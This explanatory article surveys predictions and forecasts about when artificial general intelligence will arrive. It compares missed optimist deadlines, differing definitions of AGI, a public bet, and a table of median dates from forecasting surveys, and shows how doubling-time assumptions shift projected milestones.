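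*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a different argument, that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The usual reply is that brains are physical and computers can, at least in principle, simulate physical systems. Supporters of this reply also cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But those theorems show only that a suitable network exists, and training might never find it. A better reply is that engineers may not have to model a brain at all, since they trained networks that can prove theorems without first modelling how mathematicians think.

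### The dates that optimists missed

Optimists have made confident predictions for as long as the field has existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write the General Problem Solver, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In April 2024 Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than the smartest human within about two years. Both deadlines passed without the predicted machines, at least if being smarter includes having practical and physical skills.

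Amodei usually attaches conditions to his predictions, so they need more careful reading. Fortune quotes his statement that AGI "could come as early as 2026", but this was the earliest date he considered plausible, and he added in the same 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that it could take much longer. He was writing about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. AI has come closest to this in mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra has solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. But agents failed when researchers gave them research questions in AI.

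In March 2025 Amodei also said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, his company put the share of its own code written by AI at just over 80%. His prediction was too early even for a company that uses AI far more than most. But the share had been tiny until early 2025, so a prediction of little change would have been much further off.

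Some optimists may appear to have predicted AGI's arrival correctly because they chose an easy definition of it. Earlier in 2026, Jensen Huang told Fridman that AGI already existed, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Around the same time, Brockman said AGI was "70 to 80%" there, and by September he thought it had arrived. His definition covered almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, and he expected abilities to remain uneven. This definition leaves out physical work and doesn't clearly limit how large the remaining gaps can be.

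The ten-task test that Marcus and Brundage proposed avoids this problem, and they have bet on the result. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can do eight or more. Those odds are fair only for someone who is about 91% sure that AI will do at least eight.

### Forecasts and what they forecast

Current forecasts for AGI range from 2028 to the next century, partly because they are about different things. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, has two relevant questions, and its figures below are from July 2026. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of prediction) and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AI Impacts figures come from its 2023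 survey of AI researchers.

| Source | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text-based imitation game, does well on two written tests and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder imitation game and exams, writes programs, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
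| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

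The two Metaculus dates differ by four years, perhaps partly because building the model car requires a capable robot. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical jobs but sets a very high standard for all the others. Its median of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so the median means roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

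Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers' date for tasks moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Such a large change in one year suggests that the researchers were not very sure of either date.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, an AI that can take over all of an AI company's programming. At the end of 2025 it moved its estimate about three years later. Its forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizons, and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for those horizons.

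A small difference in the doubling time changes the date considerably. Suppose automating the programming requires a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one working year, though nobody knows whether that is the right requirement. Reaching it from the 16 hours that METR measured in spring 2026 would take seven doublings. That would take until summer 2028 at four months per doubling, or until spring 2030 at the older rate of seven months.
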